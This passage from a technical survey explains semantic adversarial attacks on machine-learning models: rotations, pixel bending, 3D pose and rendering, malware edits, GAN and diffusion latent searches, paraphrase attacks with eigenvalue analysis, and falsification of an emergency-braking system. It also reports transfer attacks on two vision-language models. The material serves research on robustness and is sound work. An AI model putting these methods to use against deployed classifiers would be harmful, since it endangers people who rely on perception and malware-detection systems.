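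By contrast, Mądry and colleagues found that PGD on pixels ends with nearly the same loss wherever it starts. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that the number of settings explains the difference. With thousands of pixels to adjust, a search that can't increase the loss in one direction can usually increase it in another, but with three settings it has few other directions to try.

Grid search can miss transformations that fall between grid points, which are two degrees apart for rotation. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) repeated the comparison, also found grid search strongest, and tried a finer grid of 7,500 transformations in some experiments. The finer grid lowered accuracy only slightly more, so 775 points seem to come close to the worst case.

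Combining rotations and shifts reduced accuracy more than using either alone. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the grid search was 66.2% with shifts alone, 24.7% with rotations alone and 2.8% with both. Lost image content explains little of this drop, because CIFAR-10 accuracy still fell from 91.8% to 6.6% when a black border kept the whole picture in the frame. Training against pixel attacks did not solve the problem. On MNIST, a network trained this way had 1.2% accuracy under the grid search, compared with 26.0% for the ordinary network.

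### Bending the image

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, gave every pixel its own small displacement. The pixel at (u, v) in the new image takes its value from a nearby point in the original, (u + Δu, v + Δv). That point usually falls between pixels, so the attack blends the four surrounding values, weighted by how close they are.

Blending makes the rule differentiable. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2 and its right-hand neighbour 0.8. Sampling 0.3 of a pixel to the right gives 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, and each further tenth of a pixel adds 0.06. If both pixels had the value 0.2, moving the sampling point between them would not change the result. Displacements therefore matter most at edges, and Xiao and colleagues found the largest ones near the outlines of objects.

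The attack minimises

L_adv + τ · L_flow

where L_adv falls as the target class overtakes the others, L_flow adds up the differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels, and τ balances the two. Sliding the whole image sideways costs nothing, because all its pixels move together, while tearing or crumpling it costs a lot.

A CIFAR-10 image has 2,048 displacement settings, two for each of its 1,024 pixels. Gradients worked well here, and the attack produced its chosen wrong label on 99.6% of images with one undefended network and 98.8% with another. Bending and rotation both move pixels, so the contrast with the three-setting search fits the suspicion that gradients fail in that search because it has too few dimensions.

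To check whether people noticed the bending, Xiao and colleagues showed 93 participants an original photograph beside its altered version for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. Participants chose the altered one 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The study did not directly measure whether people would still give the altered picture its original label.

Networks trained with PGD resisted bending attacks less well than pixel attacks. Against one such network, the bending attack succeeded on 49% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 23% for FGSM. The comparison is loose, because FGSM had a fixed limit on pixel changes and the bending attack had a penalty instead of a hard limit. Blurring the bent images by averaging each pixel with its neighbours restored the right label on about half of them. But the blur is differentiable, and when Xiao and colleagues attacked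 the network and the blur together, the success rate returned to nearly 100%.

### Three-dimensional scenes

An attacker who wants to show the underside of a bus needs a renderer R and a scene description θ, because rotating the picture cannot reveal it. The description may hold a car's position, the camera angle or the coordinates of every corner of a 3D model. The rendered image is x* = R(θ).

The chain rule gives no useful gradient through an ordinary renderer, which builds objects from small triangles and decides which triangle is visible at each pixel. When a triangle moves slightly, most pixels near its edge stay the same, but one may jump from road to car. The derivative of a pixel's value with respect to the triangle's position is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump. Differentiable renderers replace the jump with a gradual transition or estimate its effect separately,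 so gradients can pass from the pixels back to the scene.

Jain and colleagues used such a renderer to attack VGG-16 on twelve object classes, including aeroplanes, buses, cars and boats. Their gradient attacks took five steps and could change the camera angle and the object's shape. For comparison, they drew five random or Halton samples per image, changing only the camera angle, and kept a misclassified sample if they found one.

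| Search | Accuracy of VGG-16 |
|---|---|
| None | 98.6% |
| Halton samples within 17 degrees | 75.7% |
| Gradient descent with projection | 65.7% |
| Random samples within 43 degrees | 58.2% |
| Iterated FGSM | 52.9% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 48.5% |
| Halton samples within 43 degrees | 27.4% |

Sampling gave the best result, as it had for rotation. The gradient attacks rendered the scene at each of five steps and computed a gradient each time, yet Jain and colleagues call sampling inefficient because each counterexample takes five trials. Halton sampling over the wide range was also the strongest search against a second network, ResNet-50, leaving 38.3% accuracy compared with 46.8% for the best gradient attack.

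Changing the camera angle reduced accuracy much more than changing the shape. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, accuracy was 89.2% when only the shape could be altered and 54.3% when only the angle could. The effect also varied by class. When both could be altered, the same attack reduced accuracy on buses from 97% to zero but left it at 88% on aeroplanes. Thirty people labelled a set of these altered images and got 98% of them right, so the attacks had generally not changed the true label.

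Attacks on a detector, which finds objects in a picture and draws boxes around them, needed several changes at once. In rendered street scenes, changing only the colour, weather, position or rotation left the detector's average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false alarms, above 98 out of 100. Changing a car's position, rotation and shape together lowered it from 99.4 to 65.9.

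In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) let objects turn to any angle and move anywhere within the camera's view, so six numbers describe each pose. They bought about 100 detailed 3D models and kept the best 30, mostly vehicles and street furniture. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, labelled 83% of them correctly in ordinary views, but it labelled the median object correctly in only 3.09% of random poses. From a correctly classified pose, turning a typical object only 8 to 10 degrees about one axis was enough to change the label.

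The 3.09% figure overstates the weakness because the random poses include distant objects that fill little of the frame and views that might puzzle a person too. Alcorn and colleagues call naming an object in an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. The small rotations are better evidence, since they started from views that the network classified correctly.

The poses that Inception-v3 got wrong with high confidence transferred to AlexNet, an older classifier, hardly better than random poses did. AlexNet got 99.9% of them wrong, compared with 99.67% of random poses. Only 10.1% of AlexNet's wrong labels matched Inception-v3's. YOLOv3, a separately trained detector, also failed on 75.5% of Inception-v3's high-confidence errors.

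For targeted attacks, Alcorn and colleagues tried 300 random poses, then improved the best one over 100 steps. With gradients estimated by finite differences, this reached the chosen wrong label in 92% of runs, against 78% with continued random search. A finite-difference step takes 18 renders in their set-up, while a random step as they describe it takes one, so part of the advantage may come from extra queries. A differentiable renderer reached only 32%. Its gradients were noisy and its images poorer, and an exact gradient formula is of little use if it describes a crude approximation of the scene. This result is not directly comparable with the other two.

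Both studies found that lighting mattered little, but neither is conclusive. Jain and colleagues saw no effect on accuracy from changing the lighting. Alcorn and colleagues compared bright, medium and dark white light from overhead and found a median difference of 2.29 percentage points between the best and worst setting for an object. Median accuracy was only 3.09%, which left little room for a larger difference. They did not try coloured light, glare or moving shadows.

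These percentages belong to the history of the subject. The classifiers date from 2012 to 2016 and learned from much narrower collections of pictures than the vision-language models of 2026, so their failure rates are no estimate of how current models would do. Pose and lighting do remain part of current attack research, in part as obstacles. An attacker who paints a pattern on a car cannot choose the angle from which a camera will see it, so the pattern p has to work on average over many scene settings:

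max over p of the average over θ of L(R(p, θ), y)

Alcorn and colleagues credit Athalye and others with using a renderer to design surface textures that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues list 3D textures, printed patches and changing light patterns among the attacks that people can carry out physically.

### Program code

Most arbitrary changes to a computer program stop it from running, whereas any hue shift still produces an image. This matters for classifiers that detect malicious software, because many of them work from a list of features instead of the program itself. A separate tool extracts these features, x = g(z), from the program z. They include which system functions the program calls and which permissions it requests.

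An attacker with gradients can work out which features to change, but the result is only a list of numbers. To use it, the attacker needs a working program z* whose features g(z*) match the list, and no such program may exist. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) distinguishes the feature space, where such lists live, from the problem space of real objects such as programs, and proves necessary and sufficient conditions for an attack in the problem space to exist. In the notation used for images, the transformation has to act before the features are extracted:

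z* = T(z; θ),  x* = g(z*)

T must meet four requirements. The attacker must be able to make the change in the file they hold, and the altered program must still run and behave as before. The program should also look ordinary to anyone who inspects it, and the change must survive any clean-up the defender performs before extracting features.

One edit usually changes more than one feature. A new function call, for example, may need supporting code that adds features of its own. *Intriguing Properties* introduces the term "side-effect features" for these unplanned changes, which may help or hinder the attack. They also make a norm budget on the feature list a poor measure of difficulty, because a harmless edit may change hundreds of features, and changing only one may be impossible without breaking the program.

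*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* identifies two main ways of searching. A gradient-driven search uses the classifier's gradient to choose promising features, then looks for program changes that come close to producing them. A problem-driven search starts from changes that keep the program valid and tests their effect on the classifier, much as a random pose search renders a scene and checks the label. The paper also judges existing methods of generating adversarial malware to be among the least robust attacks it compares.

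Semantic attacks are easier to define exactly for code than for images, because two programs have the same meaning if they behave identically on every input. But no algorithm can decide this for all pairs of programs. An attacker can use edits that preserve behaviour by construction, or can run the altered program on a set of test inputs and accept that it may behave differently on the rest.

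## Search spaces taken from learned models: image generators and paraphrases

Nobody can write a formula for every way of ageing a face or rewording a sentence. For changes like these, an attacker can use a model that has learned from examples. An image generator G turns a list of numbers z, called a latent, into a picture:

x* = G(z)

The attacker searches over z, the input to the generator G, and can use any image G can produce. Unlike a hue shift, a generator has no written rule from which a reader can work out what each setting does to a picture. It has millions of parameters, so only testing can show whether its pictures look natural and contain the requested object.

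For text, the learned model usually scores each reworded sentence for similarity to the original, and the attack discards sentences that score too low. In both cases the model replaces human judgement, and an attack can exploit the model's mistakes as well as the classifier's.

### Searching a generator's latents

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones, which pushes the generator to make better fakes. The generator here also takes a label y, so the label 3 should produce an image of a 3, and an auxiliary classifier c learns to recognise the labels.

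The attack starts from a random latent z⁰ and searches for a latent z that minimises

L = −log f(t | G(z, y)) + (λ₁/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ log c(y | G(z, y))

The first term falls as the classifier under attack, f, becomes more confident in the wrong label t. The second penalises moving any of the m latent numbers more than ε from its starting value. This penalty is meant to produce varied pictures, because without it the search might end at the same one every time. The last term falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident that the picture still shows y. The attacker needs white-box access because the gradient has to pass from f back through the generator to z.

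Song and colleagues define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that a classifier labels differently than a person would. The image doesn't have to be an altered version of an existing one. For example, an attacker could make a new stop sign with a different font and size instead of putting stickers on an old one.

Song and colleagues tested the attack on two networks with certified defences for handwritten digits. The certificates proved that no change within an L-infinity budget of 0.1 could fool the networks on more than 35% and 5.8% of images respectively. For each digit and each network, they generated 1,000 images that the network misclassified, and five people labelled each image. A majority of the labellers saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images for the first network and 88.8% for the second. These results don't contradict the certificates, which cover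 only small changes to existing images.

### Editing a given photograph

Other generators change chosen attributes of an existing picture. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) used Fader Networks, which compress a face into a code and rebuild it with an adjustable setting for each attribute, such as eyeglasses or age. The attack works the same way as one that uses differentiable rendering, but with the generator in place of the renderer. It passes the gradient from the classifier back through the generator to adjust the attribute settings, and the generator determines the rest of the face.

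Joshi and colleagues attacked a network that labelled faces as male or female with 99.7% accuracy. They used 500 photographs and compared the gradient search with taking the worst of ten random settings. They also tried AttGAN, a different attribute editor.

| Attributes the attacker could change | Accuracy after gradient search | Accuracy after ten random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeglasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
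| Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Age, chubbiness and pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Five attributes (AttGAN) | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| Six attributes (AttGAN) | 39.4% | 40.4% |

Gradient search was far stronger than random sampling with Fader Networks, the opposite of what Engstrom and colleagues found for rotation. With AttGAN, random sampling did clearly better in one case and nearly tied in the other. The usefulness of gradients therefore depends on the generator as well as on the number of settings.

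Joshi and colleagues also report that their best attack outperformed PGD, which left 26.2% accuracy. This is weak evidence that their attack is stronger, because PGD seems to have been poorly tuned. They gave it an L-infinity budget of 1.74, the largest change their own attack had made. That exceeds the 0-to-1 range used so far, so their pixel values must be on a wider scale, probably from −1 to 1. On that scale PGD could have replaced most of the picture, and a properly tuned attack should have left almost no accuracy. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced it to zero.

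An attribute is safe to change only if it has no bearing on the label. The AttGAN attacks could add a moustache, which people use as a clue when judging whether a face is male. Joshi and colleagues' main results do not include a check by human raters.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation*, tried to find such neutral attributes automatically. They trained an autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds images, to give each visible property its own number in the compressed code. One number controlled stroke thickness, and changing it could make a classifier label a 7 as a 1. Separating the properties this cleanly tends to blur the rebuilt images, so they added a GAN to sharpen them.

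### One diffusion attack, step by step

Most recent image attacks of this kind use diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to estimate the noise in a noisy picture, so it can generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. To save computation, systems such as Stable Diffusion do this on a compressed version of the picture, which serves as the latent.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, built a transfer attack on Stable Diffusion 2.0. It works as follows:

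1. **Encode.** An encoder E compresses the original picture x into a latent, z₀ = E(x).
2. **Invert.** The attack runs the denoising process backwards, adding the noise that the model would have removed. After t steps the latent is roughly √ᾱ_t · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · noise, where ᾱ_t falls as t grows. When ᾱ_t is 0.64, for example, the mixture is 0.8 parts picture to 0.6 parts noise. IDATA stops at step 20 of 50.
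3. **Nudge.** The attack adds a small change δ to the noisy latent.
4. **Denoise.** The model removes the noise again, one step at a time, using z_(t−1) = a_t z_t + b_t ε_θ(z_t, t, C). Here ε_θ is its estimate of the noise, a_t and b_t are fixed numbers, and C is the name of the true class.
5. **Decode.** A decoder turns the result back into a picture x*.
6. **Update.** A substitute classifier labels x*. The attack passes the gradient of the loss back through decoding and denoising to δ, then moves each number in δ by 0.01 in the direction that makes the true label less likely. It repeats steps 3 to 6 twenty times.

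An attacker with white-box access can use the target model's gradient in the last step instead of a substitute model's. Other attackers use the scores that the target returns to guide the denoising.

Unlike a pixel attack, this attack denoises the latent after perturbing it. Denoising pulls the latent back towards pictures like those in the training data, so the change tends to appear as a different texture or shape and less as speckle. More inversion steps let the attack alter the picture more. In tests, Pan and colleagues found that fewer steps weakened the attack, while 24 steps changed the picture more than they allowed.

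Passing a gradient through many denoising steps normally requires storing every intermediate latent. IDATA avoids this by keeping two copies of the latent and updating each with a quantity computed from the other. If an update adds h(y) to x, IDATA can recover the old x by recomputing h(y) from y and subtracting it. Rebuilding the intermediate latents this way cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes.

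IDATA also restricts δ to the low-frequency part of the latent, which holds broad shapes and little fine texture. This restriction kept images closer to the originals but lowered the average success rate from 67.1% to 64.4% when Pan and colleagues tested it alone.

### Starting from an instruction

An attacker may have no picture to start from, only a description. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, state the task as

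find x* ∈ S(text) such that M(x*) ∈ A(text)

S(text) is the set of pictures that match the instruction, M is the target model, and A(text) is the set of answers that count as wrong. For example, given a request for a realistic image of a boat, specifically a canoe, the InSUR method tries to produce a canoe that classifiers do not label as any kind of boat.

Early in denoising, the latent is mostly noise, so a classifier's response to it does not reliably predict how the classifier will label the finished picture. InSUR therefore makes a rough forecast of the finished picture in up to four large steps, calculates the gradient on that forecast and uses it to adjust the current latent. It then takes one ordinary denoising step and repeats the process. In one test, forecasting raised the success rate from 43.3% to 60.1%.

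InSUR also generates an ordinary picture from the same instruction and keeps the attacked version within a fixed L2 distance of it during denoising. Hu and colleagues call the ordinary picture an exemplar and use it in their success rate:

success = (pairs with the exemplar right and the attacked picture wrong) / (pairs with the exemplar right)

If a classifier gets 80 of 100 exemplars right and then misclassifies the attacked partners of 40 of those 80, the success rate is 50%. Leaving out the other 20 exemplars keeps the rate from counting errors on instructions that the generator or the classifier handles badly even without the attack.

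Fine-grained labels can also make an attack look more effective than it is. ImageNet has separate classes for great white sharks and tiger sharks, and confusing the two is a minor error. Hu and colleagues therefore ran a second test with broader categories, in which an attack succeeded only if the classifier's prediction fell outside the correct category.

### Success rates and image quality

Researchers commonly report two automatic measures of image quality with these attacks. Lower is better for both.

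The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two collections of pictures. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of features, and FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in the two collections:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

With a single feature, this reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is the standard deviation. FID is therefore low when two collections have similar average features and similar spread.

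Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares two pictures. It passes both through a network, takes the squared differences between their features at several layers, and adds them up with weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Identical pictures score 0.

Pan and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs using four substitute models and tested the results from each on ten other classifiers. Without an attack, the classifiers got 10.6% of the photographs wrong on average, and these errors count towards the success rates below. The clean photographs had an FID of 57.8.

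| Substitute | Average success on the ten other models | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.7% | 59.8 | 0.133 |
| Inception-v3 | 37.6% | 61.8 | 0.129 |
| Swin-B | 65.0% | 63.8 | 0.128 |
| Mixer-B | 56.6% | 64.3 | under 0.14 |

The published average success rate with Inception-v3 as the substitute is 43.0%, but this includes the 97.2% success rate on Inception-v3 itself. The other ten models in the row average 37.6%.

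ReColorAdv, Laidlaw and Feizi's hand-written colour rule, fooled the ResNet-50 substitute on 99.2% of images, slightly more often than IDATA did. But it averaged only 39.4% on the other models, so IDATA's learned search space transferred much better. IDATA beat the best earlier diffusion attacks by only 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points, though its images stayed much closer to the originals than those of ACA, one of its nearest rivals.

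IDATA also held up better than the other attacks against purification, a defence that cleans a picture, often with a diffusion model, before classifying it. With Mixer-B as the substitute, DiffPure lowered IDATA's success rate by 6.8 points and the other attacks' rates by at least 12.4 points. Such purifiers move pictures back towards what a diffusion model would produce, and IDATA already uses a diffusion model to generate its pictures.

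InSUR's average success ranged from 62.0% to 75.8% with ImageNet labels and from 47.9% to 57.4% with the broader categories, depending on the substitute model. Its LPIPS stayed below 0.05. The six target models include the substitutes, so these averages mix white-box and transfer attacks. In one setting with the broader categories, a pixel attack succeeded more often than InSUR (63.7% against 57.4%) but had a higher LPIPS (0.207 against 0.048).

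The results of IDATA and InSUR are not directly comparable because IDATA computes LPIPS against a real photograph, while InSUR computes it against another generated picture.

Most of these targets are conventional image classifiers. Hu and colleagues also asked two vision-language models to choose between "police car", "ambulance", "taxi" and "school bus". An attack that succeeded on 97.5% of images against its substitute model succeeded on 35.1% when transferred to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 22.2% when transferred to LLaVA-1.5-7B. Both vision-language models are small by the standards of late 2026.

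### What the quality measures miss

Neither FID nor LPIPS measures whether an image matches its label. If a generator produced dogs when asked for cats and cats when asked for dogs, and the two requests were equally common, the images as a whole could look exactly right and FID would not change. FID also depends heavily on the dataset. Clean photographs scored 57.8 in the main IDATA experiment but 11.1 in another on birds, so a score means little without the clean score for comparison. Hu and colleagues do not use FID as a main measure, partly because an attack might fool the network that computes it.

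LPIPS can be low even when a small change alters what a picture shows, as when a short stroke turns a 1 into a 7. IDATA also minimises LPIPS as part of its loss, so a low value shows that the optimisation worked but isn't independent evidence that people would find the pictures similar. For InSUR, a low value shows that the attacked picture resembles the exemplar, which is useful only if the exemplar is a good picture of the requested object.

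A generator's mistakes matter more in an attack than in ordinary use, because an attack selects the images for which the classifier's answer differs from the requested label. Suppose a generator produces 10,000 images of digits, and 100 of them do not show the requested digit. The classifier labels those 100 correctly and misclassifies 1% of the remaining 9,900. An attacker who collects every disagreement gets 199 images, and about half of them are the generator's errors. If a better classifier misclassifies only 0.1%, the generator's errors make up about 91% of the disagreements, so the raw success rate becomes less reliable as the classifier improves.

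Human labellers judged that 86.6% and 88.8% of Song and colleagues' images kept the intended digit overall, but only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images meant to be 1s did. Labelling error does not explain the low figures for 1s, since the labellers' majority votes were right on 99.6% of ordinary digits. The auxiliary classifier was meant to keep images true to the intended digit, but *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that the classifier's agreement cannot guarantee a realistic image, so people still have to check.

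Human checks can also give much better results. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), three people labelled each of 4,800 attacked images from StyleGAN, a GAN with separate controls for overall style and fine detail. Their majority vote matched the intended label for 98.7% of the images with altered style and 99.7% of those with altered detail. The task was fairly easy because it involved only ten kinds of scene and two kinds of object, so these figures may not carry over to ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

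The main evidence for IDATA and InSUR comes from automatic evaluation. InSUR's three-dimensional version shows why that is a weakness. A classifier recognised only 21.5% of the exemplars, and InSUR fooled it on 92.2% of the objects corresponding to those it recognised. Hu and colleagues attribute this low recognition rate to the immaturity of 3D generators. They also warn that passing gradients through a chain of denoising steps can fool the generator, so that the picture no longer matches the instruction.

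### Why text has no useful norm

An attacker can change a pixel value by 0.01, but can't make such a small numerical change to a word. Edit distance measures changes to text by counting the fewest characters that need to be inserted, deleted or replaced, but it is a poor guide to meaning. Turning "The film is worth seeing" into "The film isn't worth seeing" takes three insertions and reverses the verdict. Rewriting it as "Go and watch this movie" takes many more edits, even though the film is still being recommended.

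Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, observe that two different texts can always be told apart, so invisibility cannot define an attack on text as it does for images. They propose four kinds of constraint. An attack may have to preserve the meaning, keep the grammar correct, leave most characters unchanged or avoid making a reader suspicious. Which constraints apply depends on the situation, and preserving the meaning does not always preserve the label. For example, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label for a model that separates modern from Early Modern English.

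### Synonyms and similarity scores

Morris and colleagues list attacks that misspell, add or remove words, or paraphrase whole sentences, but the largest group replaces words with synonyms. TextFooler, for example, ranks the words in a text by their importance to the classifier's answer and replaces them one at a time until the label changes. It finds candidates with a word embedding, which gives words with similar meanings nearby vectors. It measures the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and requires a cosine of at least 0.5. It also compares the old and new sentences with a second embedding for whole sentences.

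These thresholds allow some odd substitutions. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, which is arguably correct because "baffling" and "sappy" are criticisms.

Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28, and GeneticAttack, which evolves combinations of synonyms, averaged 2.70. Both averages are well below 4, which means "agree." In half of TextFooler's texts, a grammar checker found more errors after the attack than before.

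They then raised the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added the grammar checker, leaving TextFooler's search method unchanged. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, so most of its original success depended on changes that the stricter limits rule out. Loose limits had also distorted comparisons between attacks. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but GeneticAttack's search did better under the same limits.

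The ratings measure whether a text keeps its meaning, which is a stricter test than whether it keeps its label. Replacing "ride" with "motorbike" spoils a sentence without making the review negative, so some texts with low ratings may still be valid attacks on a sentiment classifier. Ratings also depend on how the question is worded. Earlier studies often asked whether two texts were similar, and people may say yes even when one decisive word differs.

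### How far a paraphrase can move a classifier

A paraphrase attack may rewrite the whole sentence, but it still needs a similarity score to decide which versions are acceptable. The attacker measures the change in meaning with one embedding, called the proxy, while the classifier's own embedding determines its answer. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, work out how far the classifier's embedding can move while the proxy embedding barely changes.

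Let e_P be the proxy embedding, scaled to length 1, and e_M the classifier's embedding. The attacker may use any paraphrase x′ with

‖e_P(x′) − e_P(x)‖ ≤ η

where η is the paraphrase budget. This is the same as requiring a cosine of at least 1 − η²/2.

Because text is discrete, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari approximate small rewordings by a list of continuous numbers u, with u = 0 for the original sentence. The matrices J_P and J_M record how fast each embedding moves as each number changes. To a first approximation, the squared distances moved are uᵀBu for the proxy and uᵀAu for the classifier, where

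B = J_PᵀJ_P and A = J_MᵀJ_M

The attacker wants to make uᵀAu as large as possible while keeping uᵀBu at or below η². The maximum is η²λ*, where λ* is the largest λ that satisfies

Au = λBu

for some u other than zero. This λ* is a generalised eigenvalue. An ordinary eigenvalue of A would show how far a rewording moves the classifier without regard to its cost. The generalised one shows how far it moves the classifier for each unit of budget, with both distances squared.

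Take a sentence that an attacker can reword in two ways. Let u₁ make it more formal and u₂ change its word order, and suppose that

J_P = [2 0; 0 1] and J_M = [2 0; 0 3]

so B = [4 0; 0 1] and A = [4 0; 0 9]. Both embeddings respond equally to formality, but the classifier's responds three times as strongly as the proxy to word order. A solution exists when the determinant of A − λB is zero:

(4 − 4λ)(9 − λ) = 0

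This gives λ = 1 for formality and λ = 9 for word order. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker can set u₁ to 0.05 and move the classifier's embedding by 0.1, or set u₂ to 0.1 and move it by 0.3. The second distance is η√λ*, the largest possible.

Moving the embedding does not necessarily change the label, because the movement may run parallel to the boundary between two classes. Suppose that the classifier's last layer computes a score wᵀe_M + b, where w has length 1 and the sign of the score decides the label. The largest possible change in the score is η√Σ_w, where

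Σ_w = wᵀ J_M B⁻¹ J_Mᵀ w

and the label can flip only if this change exceeds the distance γ from the boundary. Let γ be 0.2. If w = (1, 0), the score depends only on the direction that formality affects. Then Σ_w is 1, the score can change by only 0.1, and the label is safe. If w = (0.6, 0.8), then Σ_w = 0.36 × 1 + 0.64 × 9 = 6.12. The score can change by about 0.25, which is enough to flip the label. λ* is 9 in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart.

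Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the theory on FinBERT, which labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral, with Sentence-BERT as the proxy. They took 190 sentences that FinBERT labelled correctly and, for 185 of them, generated a median of 35 usable paraphrases per sentence. λ* was typically 30 to 110 times as large as Σ_w, depending on how they represented the paraphrases, so the worst paraphrase direction mostly ran parallel to the boundary.

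The ratio γ/√Σ_w, the smallest budget at which the theory predicts a flip, ranked sentences well by vulnerability. In pairs where a paraphrase within a typical budget could flip only one of the two sentences, that sentence had the lower ratio 91% of the time. The ratio was much less accurate as an estimate of the budget itself. At the largest budgets, the theory predicted that 97% of sentences could flip, but at most 39% did when all the generated paraphrases were tried.

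Part of that gap comes from the search, since a few dozen paraphrases cannot cover every direction. The number needed grows exponentially with the number of ways to reword the sentence, so a failed search is weak evidence that a classifier is robust. The theory also overpredicts. In a test with artificial blends of words, its linear approximation was accurate up to a budget of about 0.03, but the closest generated paraphrase was about 0.25 from its original.

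λ* or Σ_w may be high because the classifier responds too strongly to a harmless rewording, or because the proxy responds too weakly to a real change in meaning. For example, a proxy might give "profits rose" and "profits fell" nearly the same vector because both are about profits. A good sentiment classifier should separate them widely, but the formula would count this separation as vulnerability. If the proxy did not respond to the change at all, λ* would be infinite. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add a small constant to B to keep the value finite, but this does not show which embedding is right.

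They describe a successful paraphrase as unambiguous evidence of vulnerability, which is true only if the proxy measures meaning correctly. Annotators had agreed unanimously on the labels of the original sentences, but no one labelled the paraphrases in the experiments. The 39% therefore measures how often FinBERT's answer changed, and some of those changes may have been correct.

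## From a wrong label to a system failure

The attacks described so far count as successful when a model gives the wrong answer. In a car, the model is one part of a larger system, and many of its wrong answers never change how the car drives. If a classifier misses a vehicle 150 metres ahead, it will get many more pictures of the same vehicle before the distance becomes dangerous, and a radar may detect the vehicle anyway.

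*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) presents a way to search for the errors that cause harm. Its example is an automatic emergency braking system. A camera photographs the road, a neural network decides whether the picture shows an obstacle, and a controller combines that answer with the car's speed and distance to decide whether to brake. Braking changes the car's position, which changes the next picture, forming a closed loop that tests on single pictures leave out.

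### Stating what the car must do

Nobody can define exactly which arrays of pixels show a car, but a safe distance is easy to define. Suppose that the braking system must keep the car at least two metres from an obstacle at all times. Seshia and colleagues write this requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time:

G_[0,T] ( ‖x_ego − x_obs‖₂ ≥ 2 )

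Here x_ego is the position of the car under test, x_obs is the position of the obstacle, and the double bars denote the straight-line distance between them. G ("globally") means that the condition holds at every moment from time 0 to time T. STL also has F ("eventually"), for a condition that must hold at least once, and U ("until"), for one that must hold until another becomes true. Operators can be nested, as in G_[0,60] (dist < 30 → F_[0,1] braking), which means that during the first minute, whenever an obstacle is less than 30 metres away, the car brakes within a second.

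A simulator records the positions over time, and this record is a trace. STL gives each trace a robustness value, ρ, which shows how narrowly the trace passed or failed. For the two-metre rule, it is the smallest distance minus two:

ρ = min over t of ( ‖x_ego(t) − x_obs(t)‖₂ − 2 )

A car that gets no closer than 3.5 metres has a robustness of 1.5, and one that comes within half a metre has a robustness of −1.5. A negative value means a violation. Robustness helps a search for system failures, just as the margin helps an attack on a classifier, because it shows which tests came close to failing.

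### From 1.8 million numbers to three

The camera's pictures are 1,000 by 600 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each consists of 1.8 million numbers. Each number can take 256 values, so there are 256^1,800,000 possible pictures, almost none of which show a road.

Dreossi and colleagues searched a semantic space with only three axes: the distance to the vehicle ahead, its sideways position on the road and the brightness of the picture. Each axis runs from 0 to 1, and a function γ turns each point in the space into a picture. Moving all three values from 0 to 1 changes the picture from a dark one with a nearby vehicle on the left to a bright one with a distant vehicle on the right. Every picture has the same desert highway in the background, so the search cannot find failures that involve rain or pedestrians.

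### Compositional falsification, step by step

Falsifying a requirement means finding a case that violates it. The method is compositional because it analyses the classifier separately from the rest of the car and then combines the results.

1. **Assume a perfect classifier.** The analyst simulates the car from many starting speeds and distances, replacing the neural network with a stand-in that is always right. The starting conditions that meet the requirement form a set, U⁺. From any other start, the car fails even with perfect vision.
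2. **Assume a classifier that is always wrong.** The analyst repeats the simulations with a stand-in that gets every picture wrong. The starting conditions that still meet the requirement form a second set, U⁻.
3. **Take the difference.** The region of uncertainty is U⁺ \ U⁻, the starts that are in U⁺ but not in U⁻. From these starts, the car is safe if the classifier is right and unsafe if it is wrong.
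4. **Search that region for errors.** The analyst converts the region into settings for γ, picks pictures from it by low-discrepancy sampling and runs the real classifier on them.
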